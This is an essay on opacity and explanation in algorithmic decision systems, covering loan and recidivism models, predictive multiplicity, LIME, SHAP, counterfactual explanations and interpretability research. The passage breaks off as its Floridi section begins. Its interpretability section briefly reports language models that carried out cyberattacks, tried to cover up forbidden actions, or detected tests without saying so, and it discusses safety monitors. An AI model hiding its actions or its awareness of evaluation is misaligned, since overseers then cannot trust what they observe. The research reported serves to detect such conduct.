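# Opacity and the limits of explanation in algorithmic decision systems, with Louise Amoore's account of the ethics of data-driven judgement

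## What does it mean for a decision system to be opaque?

An algorithmic decision system is software whose output, usually a score or a label, determines or influences a decision about a person or an event. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to rank patients by risk, border agencies to select travellers for questioning, and prisons to estimate who will reoffend. For many of these systems, programmers wrote a procedure that extracts the scoring rule from records of past cases, rather than writing the rule themselves. Often nobody, including the programmers, can restate that rule in words.

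This condition is usually called opacity. It matters because people who are denied a loan or parole ordinarily want reasons, and the official who denied them ordinarily owes them some. Scholars disagree about what follows from opacity. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, and his co-authors treat it as a defect in the evidence, which explanation and a clear allocation of responsibility should repair. Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, holds that no decider, human or machine, can give a complete account, and that ethics has to start from that limit. Judging between these views requires knowing what is hidden and from whom.

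### One applicant, two models

Suppose a lender keeps records of several thousand past loans. For each borrower it has two facts, the number of late payments and the years spent at the current address, and it knows whether the borrower defaulted. The two facts are the features, or inputs. The recorded outcomes are the ground truth, meaning the data that the lender treats as correct when it builds and tests the system. Training is a search for numbers, called weights, that make a formula's outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The computer starts from arbitrary weights, measures the error, shifts each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this many times. What remains at the end is the model, a fixed function that turns inputs into an output. Say that training produces this one:

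score = sigmoid(−1 + 0.8 × late payments − 0.5 × years at address)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a score between 0 and 1, so the lender can read the score as an estimated probability of default. An applicant with three late payments and two years at her address has a sum of −1 + 2.4 − 1.0 = 0.4 and a score of about 0.60.

That is not yet a decision. The lender also needs a threshold, the score above which it refuses. At a threshold of 0.5 it turns this applicant down; at 0.65 it lends her the money. She is the same person in both cases, and the training data do not fix the threshold, which depends on how the lender weighs a bad loan against a lost customer. (Amoore's account of machine decisions turns on this step, where a probability becomes a yes or a no.)

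A model like this is about as open as a model can be. Each late payment adds 0.8 to the sum for every applicant. Anyone with a calculator can also work out that a third year at the same address would have lowered her score to about 0.48, just under the stricter threshold.

A small neural network would score the same applicant in two steps. It first computes intermediate quantities, called hidden units, from the features, and then combines them into a score. In this made-up network, each of three hidden units takes a weighted sum of the two features and replaces any negative result with zero.

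| Hidden unit | Calculation for this applicant | Value | Weight in the final sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 − 0.4 | 0.9 | +1.0 |
| B | −0.5 × 3 + 1.2 × 2 + 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 − 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.5 |

The final sum, with a constant of −0.3, is −0.3 + 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.4. So the score is 0.60 again.

Every number in the network is visible, but it is still hard to say what the network bases its score on. Unit A could be given a name, perhaps "payment trouble without a settled home". Unit C is harder to name because it rises with both late payments and years at the address, and it pushes the score up. Length of residence therefore counts in the applicant's favour through A and B and against her through C. The effect of each extra year also varies. For this applicant, a third year at the address would lower the sum by 1.15, a fourth by a further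 0.65 and a fifth by a further 0.45, and the figures would be different for someone with a different payment record. Training produced these weights because together they fit the records, and it did not require any single unit to represent a reason a loan officer might give.

This network has thirteen adjustable numbers. A modest credit model with 100 inputs and two layers of 256 hidden units has about 92,000. Kimi K2, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. Someone reading those weights at one per second without a break would need more than 30,000 years, and would learn only their values. Methods such as feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output, can derive more useful information from the weights, but that information can't be read directly from them.

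### What is hidden, and from whom

Most philosophers start from a definition of opacity that comes from the study of computer simulation. Paul Humphreys used a single term for opacity in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, then distinguished a weaker and a stronger sense in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). In the weaker sense, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. In the stronger sense, it is essentially epistemically opaque to them if, given their nature, they could not know all of those elements. His examples of the stronger sense are computations so fast and complex that no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand them.

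On this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and a person. The two-feature loan formula is opaque to the applicant if the lender keeps it secret, but transparent to the analyst who fitted it. Writers on the subject do not always use the word this way. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that "opacity" may refer to a property of an AI system or to the epistemic situation of the humans dealing with it. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity also comes in degrees, which seems right, since the analyst may know most of a process but not all of it. The definition does not settle what counts as "epistemically relevant". Humphreys says only that this depends on the kind of process, and gives the example of a step in a proof that one mathematician needs as part of the justification and another skips as trivial.

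Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three causes of opacity in her 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*. The first is secrecy, when a company or state conceals how its system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people affected by a score are not trained to read code and statistics. The third, which is particular to machine learning, is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning. Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or an expert adviser can make up for missing skill, but these remedies do little about the mismatch, because an expert with full access to the system still faces it.

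Real systems mix these causes, and the mismatch is not always the important one. RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, has the same mathematical form as the two-feature loan formula, with 43 features instead of two and no deep network. But Singh and Castillo (2026) observe in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that, with such tools in general, prisoners and the staff who evaluate them typically cannot see the scoring rule. *The Ethics of Algorithms*, a literature review by Tsamados, Aggarwal, Floridi and colleagues, adds more mundane causes, including badly structured code and constant revision. Google, for example, keeps changing its main search algorithm, so anyone who wants to understand it has to keep starting again.

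In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and asks what a skilled person with full access might still be missing. She is partly responding to Humphreys, who suggested in his 2004 book that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a human could examine each step. Creel replies that checking a long enough program would take longer than a human lifetime. Even a completed check might not help, because someone can follow every step without understanding how the steps together produce the result, or how much each contributed. The thirteen-number network is a small example of this second problem, since the reader has traced every step of it and may still not understand how they produce the result.

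She proposes to split transparency into kinds that can come apart:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data.

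Creel notes that machine learning complicates the scheme because it involves two algorithms. Engineers know the learning procedure well because they wrote it, but they lack functional transparency about the decision procedure it produced. They can trace how every unit in a small network responds to a new input and still be unable to say why the network classifies correctly.

The scheme is useful because it shows where to look for a given fault. Creel's example of missing structural transparency comes from cosmology, where researchers compared the results of the same calculation in two standard software packages and found previously unknown coding errors. Her example for run transparency is recidivism scoring, which often uses the number of prior arrests. If police arrest people of one race more readily for the same conduct, that bias enters through the data. A defendant's lawyer could study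 the algorithm and the code for months without finding it, because finding it requires knowing how the data were collected and what the software did with them.

### Equally good models that disagree

The discussion so far takes the model as given, but the lender's analyst could have ended up with a different one. This adds a problem that inspecting the model cannot remove.

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a formula, and typically many of the resulting formulas have errors within one per cent of the lowest. Breiman printed three such formulas. Only one variable appears in more than one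 of them, so each formula supports a different conclusion about which variables matter. He also trained one small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

For Breiman this was mainly a warning to scientists who read a single fitted model as a picture of nature. The problem is more direct when a model makes decisions about people, because models of nearly equal accuracy can give the same person different labels. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of this. Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that could change if the deployed model were replaced with a single competing model of nearly the same accuracy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose label would change under at least one such model. The paper tested these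 measures on ProPublica's data about COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. One competing model was only 1% less accurate than the best model but gave different labels to more than 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the label of 44%.

When there are only two possible labels, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. It follows, as Marx and colleagues prove, that discrepancy is at most twice the best model's error rate plus the tolerated gap in accuracy. Models can reach this limit. In the paper's toy problem with 100 cases, four linear models each get 25 wrong, any two of them disagree on 50, and there is no case on which all four agree. Recidivism is hard to predict and error rates are high, so the bound leaves room for many disagreements.

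Counting only the labels on which models differ can also miss some of their disagreement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two models agree on every yes and no, yet one assigns a person a risk of 9.3% and the other 40.0%. If a lender using such models later moved its threshold to 20%, that person's outcome would depend on which model it used.

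The extent of this varies a great deal in practice, and some recent evidence is milder. Singh and Castillo built a dataset of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons, searched for alternatives to RisCanvi, and found 78 simple scoring systems of similar accuracy and similar fairness between groups. Although the systems' weights varied widely, two systems picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The disagreements clustered near the threshold. These figures are compatible with the COMPAS result because the methods differed. Marx and colleagues searched all linear models for the worst case, whereas Singh and Castillo counted over the pool of models their search had found, and they admitted only models in which signs of rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. Sensible constraints of that kind probably remove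 some of the arbitrariness, but the label for around 30% of the test group, or more than 550 people released in 2019, still depended on which of the 78 systems was used.

The cause of such differences can be trivial. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks in pools of 100, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing only the starting weights often produced more disagreement about individual cases than changing only the order of the training data. On three tabular datasets, it also generally produced the least overlap in the features that explanation methods picked out when two networks gave the same answer. This is only indirect evidence about what the networks use, since it relies on the explanation methods, but it fits with what Breiman saw.

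Whether a different score leads to a different decision depends on who or what acts on it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models from the same features but slightly different historical data, and the models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show admissions officers. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise the chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not use the score as a cut-off at any stage. If a lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.5, by contrast, switching models changes the decision for any applicant whose score crosses that line.

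### Explaining a decision and justifying it

People who complain that a system is opaque may be asking for an explanation of the model, an explanation of one decision, or a justification of that decision. Someone who supplies one of these can easily believe they have supplied another.

Explaining a model means saying how its outputs depend on its inputs in general, which the formula does for the two-feature loan model. Explaining a decision means saying what produced this result for this applicant. Her late payments added 2.4, her two years at the address and the constant each subtracted 1.0, and the resulting score of 0.60 was over the lender's threshold of 0.5. With a formula this simple, one explanation nearly contains the other. With the network, however, "One more year at your address would have lowered the sum by 1.15" is true of this applicant and false of her neighbour. Creel argues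 more generally that understanding single predictions cannot substitute for understanding the model.

A justification gives the reasons a decision is right, or at least permissible. The applicant cannot learn from the arithmetic why a lender may hold a recent move against her, whether the default records were accurate, or why the threshold should be 0.5. Anyone with access to RisCanvi's weights could explain each of its scores exactly, but the scores are hard to justify. When Singh and Castillo checked its predictions for prisoners released in 2019, they found that it had failed to flag 84% of those who reoffended and returned to prison. An earlier external audit had documented different false alarm rates for Spanish nationals and foreigners.

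A selection can also be justified when no fact about the people selected explains why they were chosen. A city with fewer public flats than equally needy families may hold a lottery, which Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, cite as a case where leaving the outcome to chance is justifiable. The justification lies in the decision to draw lots, which somebody made deliberately and can defend. Black and colleagues contrast this with arbitrary selection, in which nobody considered the choice or perhaps even noticed that there was one. Picking one model from many that perform about equally well is usually arbitrary in this sense.

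This is why Black and colleagues think multiplicity threatens justification in particular. A lender would naturally defend a refusal by saying that it used the most accurate model available. But if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, accuracy no longer justifies refusing it rather than approving it. Black and colleagues call this a "crisis in justifiability". They also cite work by Anders and colleagues on two credit models that make identical predictions in every case, although the explanation of one points to gender and that of the other to income and tax payments. An applicant who received the second explanation would know nothing of the first.

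Not everyone sees a crisis. Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have argued that an isolated arbitrary decision is not in itself a moral wrong, but that it becomes wrong when every lender uses the same system and the same people are refused everywhere. The legal scholar Pauline Kim has pointed out that nobody is entitled to have one particular model chosen over an equally accurate alternative. Much of this dispute is over what a lender must show to justify a refusal. If it must show that refusal was the only defensible outcome, it cannot do so for many people near the threshold. If it need only show that it followed an accurate and fair procedure, it often can, though it should then be able to explain why it chose that model. Medicine may call for the stricter standard. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) raises the difficulty that patients cannot meaningfully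 consent to decisions whose rationale changes unpredictably from one valid model to the next.

Singh and Castillo propose that prisons give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the near-equal models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. This does not require a better explanation of any model. Compared with a single scoring system fitted to the same records, it cut the rate of false alarms from 43% to 28% but raised the rate of missed reoffenders from 17% to 31%. Whether that trade is acceptable is a question about punishment and public safety, and knowing every weight in all 78 models would not help to answer it.

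## Can explanation methods recover the grounds of a decision?

A lender that uses the small network can compute an applicant's score and still be unable to tell her its grounds, meaning the considerations that in fact produced it. Most tools for this purpose give post hoc explanations. They leave the model as it is and use a separate method to produce an account of its output afterwards. Such an account is faithful if it matches the process that actually produced the output. It can be clear and plausible without being faithful, and the person reading it usually has no independent way to check. (Whether explanations improve people's decisions is a further question, which depends on the people as well as the method.)

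### Fitting a simpler model nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a model with a simpler one around a single case, such as one applicant's record. LIME makes many altered copies of the record, runs each through the model and notes the score. It then fits a linear formula with only a few features to the results, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. The features with large coefficients count as the important ones. Because LIME only has to run the model, it works on any classifier, including one whose code is secret.

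The result depends on how far from the applicant the copies range. For the applicant with three late payments and two years at her address, we can fit a straight line to the small loan network's final sum while varying only the years. With copies at one, two and three years, each extra year lowers the sum by 1.15. With equally weighted copies from zero to four years, the figure is 0.93. Neither figure is wrong, because the network's response to length of residence bends and a straight line averages over the bends. Nothing in the network determines how wide the neighbourhood should be. LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines these sources of uncertainty and warns users not to overlook them.

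### Dividing the credit

The other widely used approach borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it to models under the name SHAP. The features are the players and the model's output is what they win. The credit for feature i is

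φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of features in S, and ! means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others take values from a baseline, such as the training data. The second bracket is therefore the change in this average from adding i to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the change from adding i, averaged over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

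Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP's way of assigning credit is the only one within a broad class of additive explanations that has a certain set of desirable properties. One of those properties is that the credits add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score. The credits are hard to compute exactly. A model with 43 features, as many as RisCanvi has, allows about 8.8 trillion groups of features. Exact calculation is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as features are added. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that SHAP's general-purpose version avoids this problem by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. The features in credit records are seldom independent, and people rarely need SHAP to explain a linear model.

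Even when the calculation is exact, it is still unclear what the numbers mean. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1, for refusal, only if an applicant has both a past default and another open loan. This applicant has both and is compared with a baseline person who has neither.

| Method | Calculation for either feature | Credit | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the feature from her record | 1 − 0 | 1 | Would she have got the loan without it? |
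| Add the feature alone to the baseline | 0 − 0 | 0 | Would it have been enough to refuse her? |
| Shapley value | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 | 0.5 | What is its share, averaged over both orders of adding the two? |

All three answers are correct. Each fact was necessary for the refusal, neither was sufficient, and if responsibility must be divided between them, symmetry requires equal shares. Which number measures a feature's importance depends on what someone wants to know. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the credits of 1, while someone checking whether the lender refuses people merely for having a second loan needs the credits of 0.

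Now suppose a different lender refuses anyone who has either a past default or another open loan. For the same applicant, removing either feature alone changes nothing, so each gets 0. Adding either one alone to the baseline is enough for a refusal, so each gets 1. The Shapley values are still 0.5 and 0.5, the same as for the first lender, although she needs to clear up only one of her problems for the first lender and both for the second.

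The scores also depend on the baseline. SHAP often compares an applicant with past applicants instead of a blank record. If 10% of them had a default and 90% had another open loan, with no link between the two, then under the first lender's rule SHAP assigns 0.855 to her default and 0.055 to her open loan. Her record and the rule have not changed, but the scores now measure how she differs from other applicants, most of whom also had another loan.

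### The smallest change that reverses the result

A counterfactual explanation gives up on dividing credit and describes a nearby case with a different outcome: "If you had lived at your address for another year, you would have got the loan." To find such cases, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed solving an optimisation problem:

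min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The applicant's actual record is x, and x′ is the altered record being sought. The first term penalises altered records for which the model, f, misses the desired output, y′. The second term, d, measures the distance between the two records and so penalises large changes. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. In practice the software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues favoured a distance that divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adds up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

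With the two-feature loan formula and a threshold of 0.5, the applicant's sum has to fall from 0.4 to zero. In whole numbers, either one more year at her address or one fewer late payment would be enough. If applicants typically differ by four years in residence but by only one late payment, the method picks the extra year because it is the smaller change relative to the usual variation (a quarter of it, rather than all of it).

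This explanation has an advantage over LIME and SHAP, which is that anyone able to run the model can check it. One feeds in x′ and sees whether the answer changes. There is no approximation to worry about. But it is a single fact about the model and leaves out most of the grounds. The applicant learns nothing about the late payment, which would have served equally well, and it was the choice of distance that kept it from her. The calculation also changes an entry in a record, not a life. Someone who takes a second job to raise her income may also move house, and the model will see both. And if the lender has meanwhile switched to another model of equal accuracy, the promised change may no longer be enough. (Wachter and colleagues had European data protection law in view, and the method's legal use has its own difficulties.)

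### When the methods disagree

The lender's analyst can run several of these methods on one refusal. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. They minded when two methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the raw numbers differed, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's credits are on different scales. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

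Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four based on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. On images, LIME and SHAP, which divided each picture into patches, shared 95% of their top patches, but two of the gradient methods ranked individual pixels with almost no correlation (0.001).

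Some of this disagreement is to be expected because the methods measure different things. In the two-feature loan formula, the gradient is 0.8 for late payments and −0.5 for years at the current address, so late payments rank first. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the applicant's own value. For an applicant with one late payment and four years at her address, this gives 0.8 and −2.0, so years rank first. Both results are exact, and the formula has no hidden parts. The COMPAS results fit this explanation. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered inputs. Gradient × Input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, which also takes account of how far each input is from a baseline. Agreement between the two groups was poor.

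The way people use the methods is still a problem. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses either reflected an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or showed no idea how to choose. The explanations also tended to disagree at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression. This suggests that the methods disagree not only because they answer different questions but also because more complex models are harder to approximate.

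*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models partly for agreement between explanation methods, so that the developer can trade some accuracy for more agreement. This may well yield a smoother model that is easier to approximate. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is at best weak evidence that either is faithful.

### What attributions cannot reveal

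In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which PNAS published in 2024, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the usual readings of feature attributions are unreliable for a large class of methods. People usually take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the score, and a zero to mean that the feature makes no difference.

The class consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and their advocates often cite such properties as reasons to trust them.

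The theorem needs two further assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within a neighbourhood of the applicant's value, and the baseline must include some cases outside that neighbourhood. Second, the family of possible models must include models that combine any local behaviour one wants to test for with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. A family containing only linear models does not, but most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

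Now suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near this applicant, say that the score rises with income or that it falls. She may use any rule she likes, so long as it looks only at the attributions. Call her rule's specificity the chance that it keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity the chance that it switches to the second when that is true, taking the worst case over all models that fit each hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

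specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on each, which reaches this limit, so no rule based on the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

A model with only one feature, income, shows why. Completeness then makes the attribution equal to the applicant's score minus the average score, so if she scores 0.6 and the average is 0.4, income gets +0.2. Two models can both produce these figures even if the score rises with income near hers in one and falls in the other, because the scores of much richer or poorer people can bring the average to 0.4 in both. The proof extends this to many features by showing that one can pair any local behaviour with any attribution by adjusting the model elsewhere. The two lenders with identical Shapley values were a small example of this.

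Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinarily trained models, training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether attributions showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. LIME and two gradient methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all five methods were close to guessing. In one study of clinical trials, researchers had concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria did not affect the estimated benefit to patients. The theorem rules out that inference without further support.

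The result is narrower than its title suggests, because it does not show that a model's behaviour is unknowable. For small enough changes to the input, the plain gradient is perfectly reliable. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model many times on altered inputs. An analyst who wants to know whether more income would help this applicant can change the income, rerun the model and compare the outputs.

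*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a different limit, starting from Breiman's Rashomon effect, in which different models perform almost equally well. Suppose income and credit limit are strongly correlated, and one good model relies more on income while an equally good one relies more on credit limit. A faithful ranking of the features has to put income first for one model and credit limit first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A complete ranking (in another sense of the word) has to place one feature above the other, without ties. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete. The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

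How unevenly importance is divided between two correlated features, such as income and credit limit, depends on the kind of model. Lasso, a way of fitting linear formulas that drops redundant features, can assign all the importance to one and none to the other. Random forests, which average many decision trees, come closer to an even split as the number of trees grows. The easiest requirement to give up is completeness, which means ranking every feature. A lender could report that income and credit limit mattered together without ranking them, which is less informative but would still hold if the model changed.

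Someone with a motive to hide what a model relies on can also make its post hoc explanations misleading on purpose.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that in high-stakes settings people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that fails to match in some cases gives some people a wrong account of the decision about them, without their knowing it.

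Rudin's alternatives include short lists of rules and scoring systems with a few small whole-number weights. One of her rule lists predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be rearrested within two years. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no rearrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can apply the rules to himself in seconds and spot an error in his record that would change the prediction.

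Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful recorded facts such as age or number of convictions. Part of her reason is the Rashomon effect. When very many models are almost equally accurate, there is a good chance that some are simple, and the lender can then choose a readable one with little loss of accuracy. The 78 simple scoring systems that Singh and Castillo found are what one would expect if she is right. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, arguing that it is unclear that a high-stakes decision ever requires an opaque model, and that most people who use one have not tried to build a readable alternative.

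The claim is weakest for images, sound and ordinary language. A pixel has no fixed meaning, and no short list of rules about pixels will find a tumour. Contrary to Rudin, Lundberg and Lee start from the observation that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin proposes readable models for vision, which classify a picture by comparing parts of it with typical examples. But a deep network still computes the similarity, so the comparison itself is partly opaque. Size also limits how readable a model can be, since a list of 5,000 rules is no easier to understand than a network.

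A readable model also reveals only how it works, not whether the arrest records behind its rules are biased or, as with RisCanvi, how many reoffenders it misses. For lenders and courts working from a few dozen recorded facts, Rudin's case seems strong enough that anyone who prefers an opaque model should have to show how much more accurate it is. Her argument offers little to a hospital that reads scans or to anyone relying on a language model.

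### Looking inside the network

For those systems, some researchers have turned to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks by finding out what their internal parts represent and how they interact. Early on, single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Researchers usually attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. They therefore trained a second network to re-express the first one's activity in a much larger set of units, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They call these units features, though they are not inputs like the features of a credit model.

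The most detailed published example came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a stand-in for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million such features. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, kept only the most important parts of the resulting graph, and grouped features with related meanings. They then tested the graph by suppressing or activating groups of features in the original model and observing what changed.

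In one test, the researchers gave the model the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph contained a path that led from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. It also contained a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another test, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit".

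These experiments come much closer to the grounds of an output than LIME or SHAP does, because the researchers altered an intermediate step and the answer changed as the graph predicted. But the experiments were selected from the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found planned rhymes in about half the poems. The stand-in reproduces the original imperfectly, and it takes as given the attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words. Even when the method succeeds, the published diagrams cover a small fraction of what the model was doing. Lindsey and colleagues warned that a safety audit using the method would be quite likely to miss an important computation.

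By then enthusiasm for mapping whole models was fading. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and that features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to the label. For practical jobs such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

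Anthropic's team made a similar announcement a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and that it now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for partial answers had become pressing. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning are likely to miss more. Researchers also needed to investigate why models had carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

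One tool that suits the new aim translates a network's internal activity into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. The descriptions may still be unfaithful, because training rewards accurate reconstruction of the numbers and does not directly reward truth. In principle, the two copies could develop wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.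 Lindsey reports that Anthropic's working monitors now draw on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

Not everyone has given up on the larger project. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as the specially trained features do, which calls into question the need for a second network. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argues that the evidence for superposition was misread, and estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job. (He counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately.)

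His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) have since measured a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Another model, given a short written description of a neuron, could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is easier than distinguishing between two similar passages. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the performance that they could have restored after removing the neuron.

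A 2023 OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different measures, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, so the jump may be less dramatic than it looks. He regards the work as important but overpraised. Good descriptions of neurons would make it much easier to investigate a particular output, but they would not by themselves supply its grounds because, as Creel argued, someone can know each step without understanding the whole.

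## How does Floridi frame the problem of opaque evidence?

Luciano Floridi and his co-authors begin with what an output is for. A score is evidence on which somebody acts, and opacity is one of several ways in which that evidence can be poor. Mittelstadt, Allo, Taddeo, Wachter and Floridi worked this out in *The Ethics of Algorithms: Mapping the Debate* (2016), a literature review that others have since used to sort the subject. (The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, for instance, reproduces an adapted version of their map.)

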